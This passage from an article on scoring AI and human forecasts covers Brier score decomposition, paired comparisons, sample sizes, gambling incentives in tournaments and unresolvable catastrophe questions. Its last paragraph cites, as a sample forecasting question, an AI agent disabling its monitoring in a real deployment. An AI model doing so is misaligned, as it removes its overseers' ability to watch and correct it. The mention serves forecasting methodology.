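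Li and colleagues don't decompose the other models' scores. On the later questions, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Qwen2.5 32B, an older open model, scored 0.210, which was not significantly better than the base rate. Its 7B version scored 0.234, which was worse than the base rate.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public contest in which AI agents forecast Polymarket questions and receive an "Alpha Score", the market's Brier score minus their own. The published decomposition comes from a simulation, in which some agents have the names of real models, but only as placeholders for a later contest. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov sorted each simulated agent's predictions, about 350 in total, into ten bins. The uncertainty term was 0.250.

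| Simulated forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents that start from the true probability | 0.005–0.012 | 0.059–0.065 | 0.195–0.196 |
| Two agents that start from the market price | 0.006–0.009 | 0.048–0.059 | 0.201–0.207 |
| Market price | 0.008 | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| Random numbers | 0.096 | 0.009 | 0.338 |

Resolution varies more than reliability among the forecasters other than the random one, because the design gave some agents better information than others. Most of the differences in reliability could be chance. With 350 predictions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's reliability term would average about 0.005 and exceed 0.010 about one time in twenty.

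*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compares forecasts on 100 Polymarket questions from five ways of organising agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the five predictions about how these set-ups would affect reliability and resolution were right about the direction of the effect. But no difference between any two set-ups remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

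Errors measured in an earlier generation of models show more clearly where forecasters differ. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average overestimate | Brier score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.156 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.140 | 0.162 |
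| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.118 | 0.169 |

The last column subtracts the square of the average overestimate, which is how much the score would improve if every prediction were lowered by the average overestimate. This correction removes about 70% of the gap between Claude and Gemini and 40% of the gap between Claude and GPT-4o, so calibration explains much of the difference between these models. The combined forecast of Metaculus users scored 0.084, which is 0.077 better than Claude, and correcting Claude's average overestimate would close only 0.005 of that gap. Claude's expected calibration error was 0.079, so its reliability term was probably around 0.01, and most of the remaining gap must come from resolution. The human forecasters could follow the news, while the models had only the question and some background.

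These results all concern general questions, and none of the studies gives separate results for AI safety. The later questions that Li and colleagues used, for example, include 243 about sport, 178 about cryptocurrency and 115 about the weather. A model may have better or worse information about AI incidents than about football, so its reliability and resolution terms could be quite different for AI safety questions.

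### Scores from different question sets

Paleka and colleagues' example of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5% also shows why comparing Brier scores can mislead when forecasters answer different questions. If each half were a separate tournament, a forecaster who always stated the base rate would score 0.25 in the first and 0.0475 in the second. A skilled forecaster who scored 0.15 in the first would have a worse score, about three times as high, than someone who showed no skill in the second.

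The Brier skill score corrects for the different base rates, but MacKay (2025) notes in *Who has the best probabilities?* that rescaling a score also rescales the penalty for errors. Misstating every probability by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score in both tournaments, which is 4% of the base-rate score in the first and 21% in the second. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events and base rates.

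Claude Sonnet scored 0.161 on Spiro's questions, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.186 on those of Li and colleagues. These scores don't show that the newer model is worse at forecasting, because they also depend on the questions. When Spiro removed the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the older model's score rose to 0.212, although its predictions hadn't changed.

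Forecasters who answer the same questions can be compared directly, because the unknown floor cancels out of the difference between their scores. Pairing scores by question also reduces random variation in that difference. On the later Polymarket questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183, with a 95% interval from 0.173 to 0.193, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.192, with an interval from 0.181 to 0.203. These intervals overlap, but on the 1,501 questions that both models answered, Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.017. Without pairing, an interval this narrow would require more than three times as many questions. The evidence is still weak, because this was one of five comparisons and its interval barely excludes zero.

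Comparisons should include only questions that both forecasters answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to 1,152 of the 1,502 later questions, and Li and colleagues left out the rest when comparing it with other models. If they had filled in 0.5 for the missing answers, the model's score would have reflected its ability to follow the required format as well as its forecasting ability.

### How many questions separate two forecasters

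MacKay compares a forecaster who knows every true probability with one whose predictions are always off by 0.1. On questions with even odds, the better forecaster's Brier score is 0.01 lower on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 questions, the standard deviation of the average difference is 0.01, and the worse forecaster has about a 16% chance of being ahead. After 400 questions, this chance is about 2%.

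A similar calculation works for two real forecasters, even though nobody knows the true probabilities. If their predictions typically differ by d, the difference between their average scores over N questions has a standard deviation of at most d/√N. For predictions that differ by 0.1 on 100 questions, the limit is 0.01, so a lead of more than 0.02 would be hard to explain by luck.

MacKay applied this to his university department's tournament for the 2010 football World Cup. He won by 0.002 over 64 matches, beating a head of department who had been copying bookmakers' odds, and concludes that he was probably lucky.

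Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many predictions an agent needs for an 80% chance of showing that it beats the market. They assume even odds and predictions that differ from the market price by 0.15.

| True lead over the market | Predictions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

A Brier score lead of 0.02 over the market is large. An agent that always gave the true probability, while the market was always off by 0.15, would lead by 0.0225 on average. The best agents in their simulation led by only 0.003 to 0.005, and 350 predictions were too few to establish that any of them was better than the market.

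The small number of events again limits how well we can evaluate forecasts of unlikely AI incidents. It takes about 300 independent questions to tell whether 5% or 10% is the correct forecast.

### Why a prize for first place rewards extreme predictions

A strictly proper score rewards honesty when forecasters want the best expected score, but a prize for first place gives them a different goal. Suppose two forecasters have one question left, and the one in second place is behind by 0.2 in total squared difference. Both believe the event has a 30% chance, and the leader reports 30%. If the second forecaster also reports 30%, she is certain to lose. If she reports 50% and the event happens, she gains 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24 and wins. Reporting 50% increases her expected squared difference by 0.04, but raises her chance of the prize from zero to 30%.

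The leader may have the opposite incentive. Near the end of his tournament, MacKay replaced his own predictions with more cautious ones to protect his lead. He found that the cautious predictions almost matched the bookmakers' odds.

He recommends collecting all forecasts in advance and making any reward proportional to the score, instead of paying it only above some threshold. Collecting forecasts in advance stops these late changes, but people can still gamble from the start. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning instead of the chance that each answer was right.

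### Questions that share a cause

Gambling works especially well when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 predicting American politics and economics in 2025. Many answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners, while a gambler picks one and answers every question as if that candidate had won.

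Suppose each of 1,000 questions has an 80% chance of "yes" if one candidate wins an election and a 20% chance if the other does, and the two candidates are equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25. A gambler who says 80% every time scores 0.16 if the first candidate wins and 0.52 if the other does, for an average of 0.34. The honest forecaster's expected score is better, but the gambler has a 50% chance of beating her by a wide margin. If another gambler bets on the other candidate, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly take first place.

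Adding questions about 2025 would not help, because they would depend on the same election. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new forecasting date, so that any one election affects only one period. Questions about AI incidents could have the same problem, for example if most depend on whether companies release a certain kind of agent.

A shared cause can also make good forecasts look miscalibrated. Suppose there are 100 questions, each about whether a different cardinal will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. A second gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to each of the others, and one of the favourites wins. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The second is not, because 20% of the cardinals given 10% became pope, and none of those given 0.5% did. But the second forecaster has the better Brier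 score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, because a resolution of 0.0019 outweighs a reliability term of 0.0005. Paleka and colleagues use the example to argue that calibration can penalise useful forecasts. Part of the trouble is that only one cardinal can win, so the frequency among the five favourites has to be 20% or 0% and can never equal the forecast of 10%.

Agreement between several models may also be weaker evidence than it appears. Spiro found that the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and concluded that the models behave like a single source with some noise. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because each error is a prediction minus the same outcome. The errors of a forecaster who always says 10% and one who always says 60% are perfectly correlated, even though the two never agree. The 0.77 figure therefore overstates how similar the models' judgement is,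 but it does mean that averaging their predictions would cancel little of their error.

### Forecasts that have no outcome yet

A forecast that AI has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 has no Brier score until the event happens or the century ends. One substitute is to compare the forecast with a market price. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) did this for Polymarket questions closing between September 2026 and 2030. The average squared difference between a model's prediction and the current price ranged from 0.066 to 0.080 across four models.

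Scoring a model by the squared distance between its forecast and the market price measures agreement with the market. It measures accuracy only if events happen as often as the price implies, whatever the model predicts. In that case, the squared distance equals the expected increase in the model's Brier score from departing from the price. But this assumes that the model knows nothing the market doesn't. If the market puts an AI incident at 2% and the true chance is 10%, a model that says 10% gets a penalty of 0.0064, while one that copies the market gets none. Prices are an even poorer guide to human extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen.

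Scoring only the questions that already have answers is also a mistake. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether various AI incidents will happen by 2030, and each incident has a 10% chance. By 2028, perhaps five of the incidents have happened. The other 95 questions are still open, so every resolved question has the answer "yes", and a correct forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 benchmark by Halawi and colleagues had resolved before their deadlines in this way. They recommend using a question only when every possible answer could be known by the time of scoring. Questions about extinction can't meet this condition because nobody would be left to record a "yes", so a forecast of 0% would get the best possible score whenever anyone was able to score it.

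Years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence. Suppose that at the start of 2027 one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance by the end of 2100 and another gives it 50%, and both assume the same annual risk throughout the 74 years. The first forecaster's probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 98.6%, and the second's is 91.1%. Ten such years would favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.08. If the second forecaster expected most of the risk to come after 2050, those ten years might not favour either forecaster.

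Forecasts can be checked in two ways before the question resolves. One is to look for contradictions, such as a forecaster giving a catastrophe a 10% chance by 2050 but only a 5% chance by 2100. The other is for forecasters to commit to predictions about nearer events that are more or less likely if their arguments are right, such as whether an agent will disable its monitoring in a real deployment by 2028. If two forecasters give different answers to enough of these questions, comparing their scores on those questions can show which of them predicts such events better. The scores would not test their reasoning from smaller incidents to a catastrophe.
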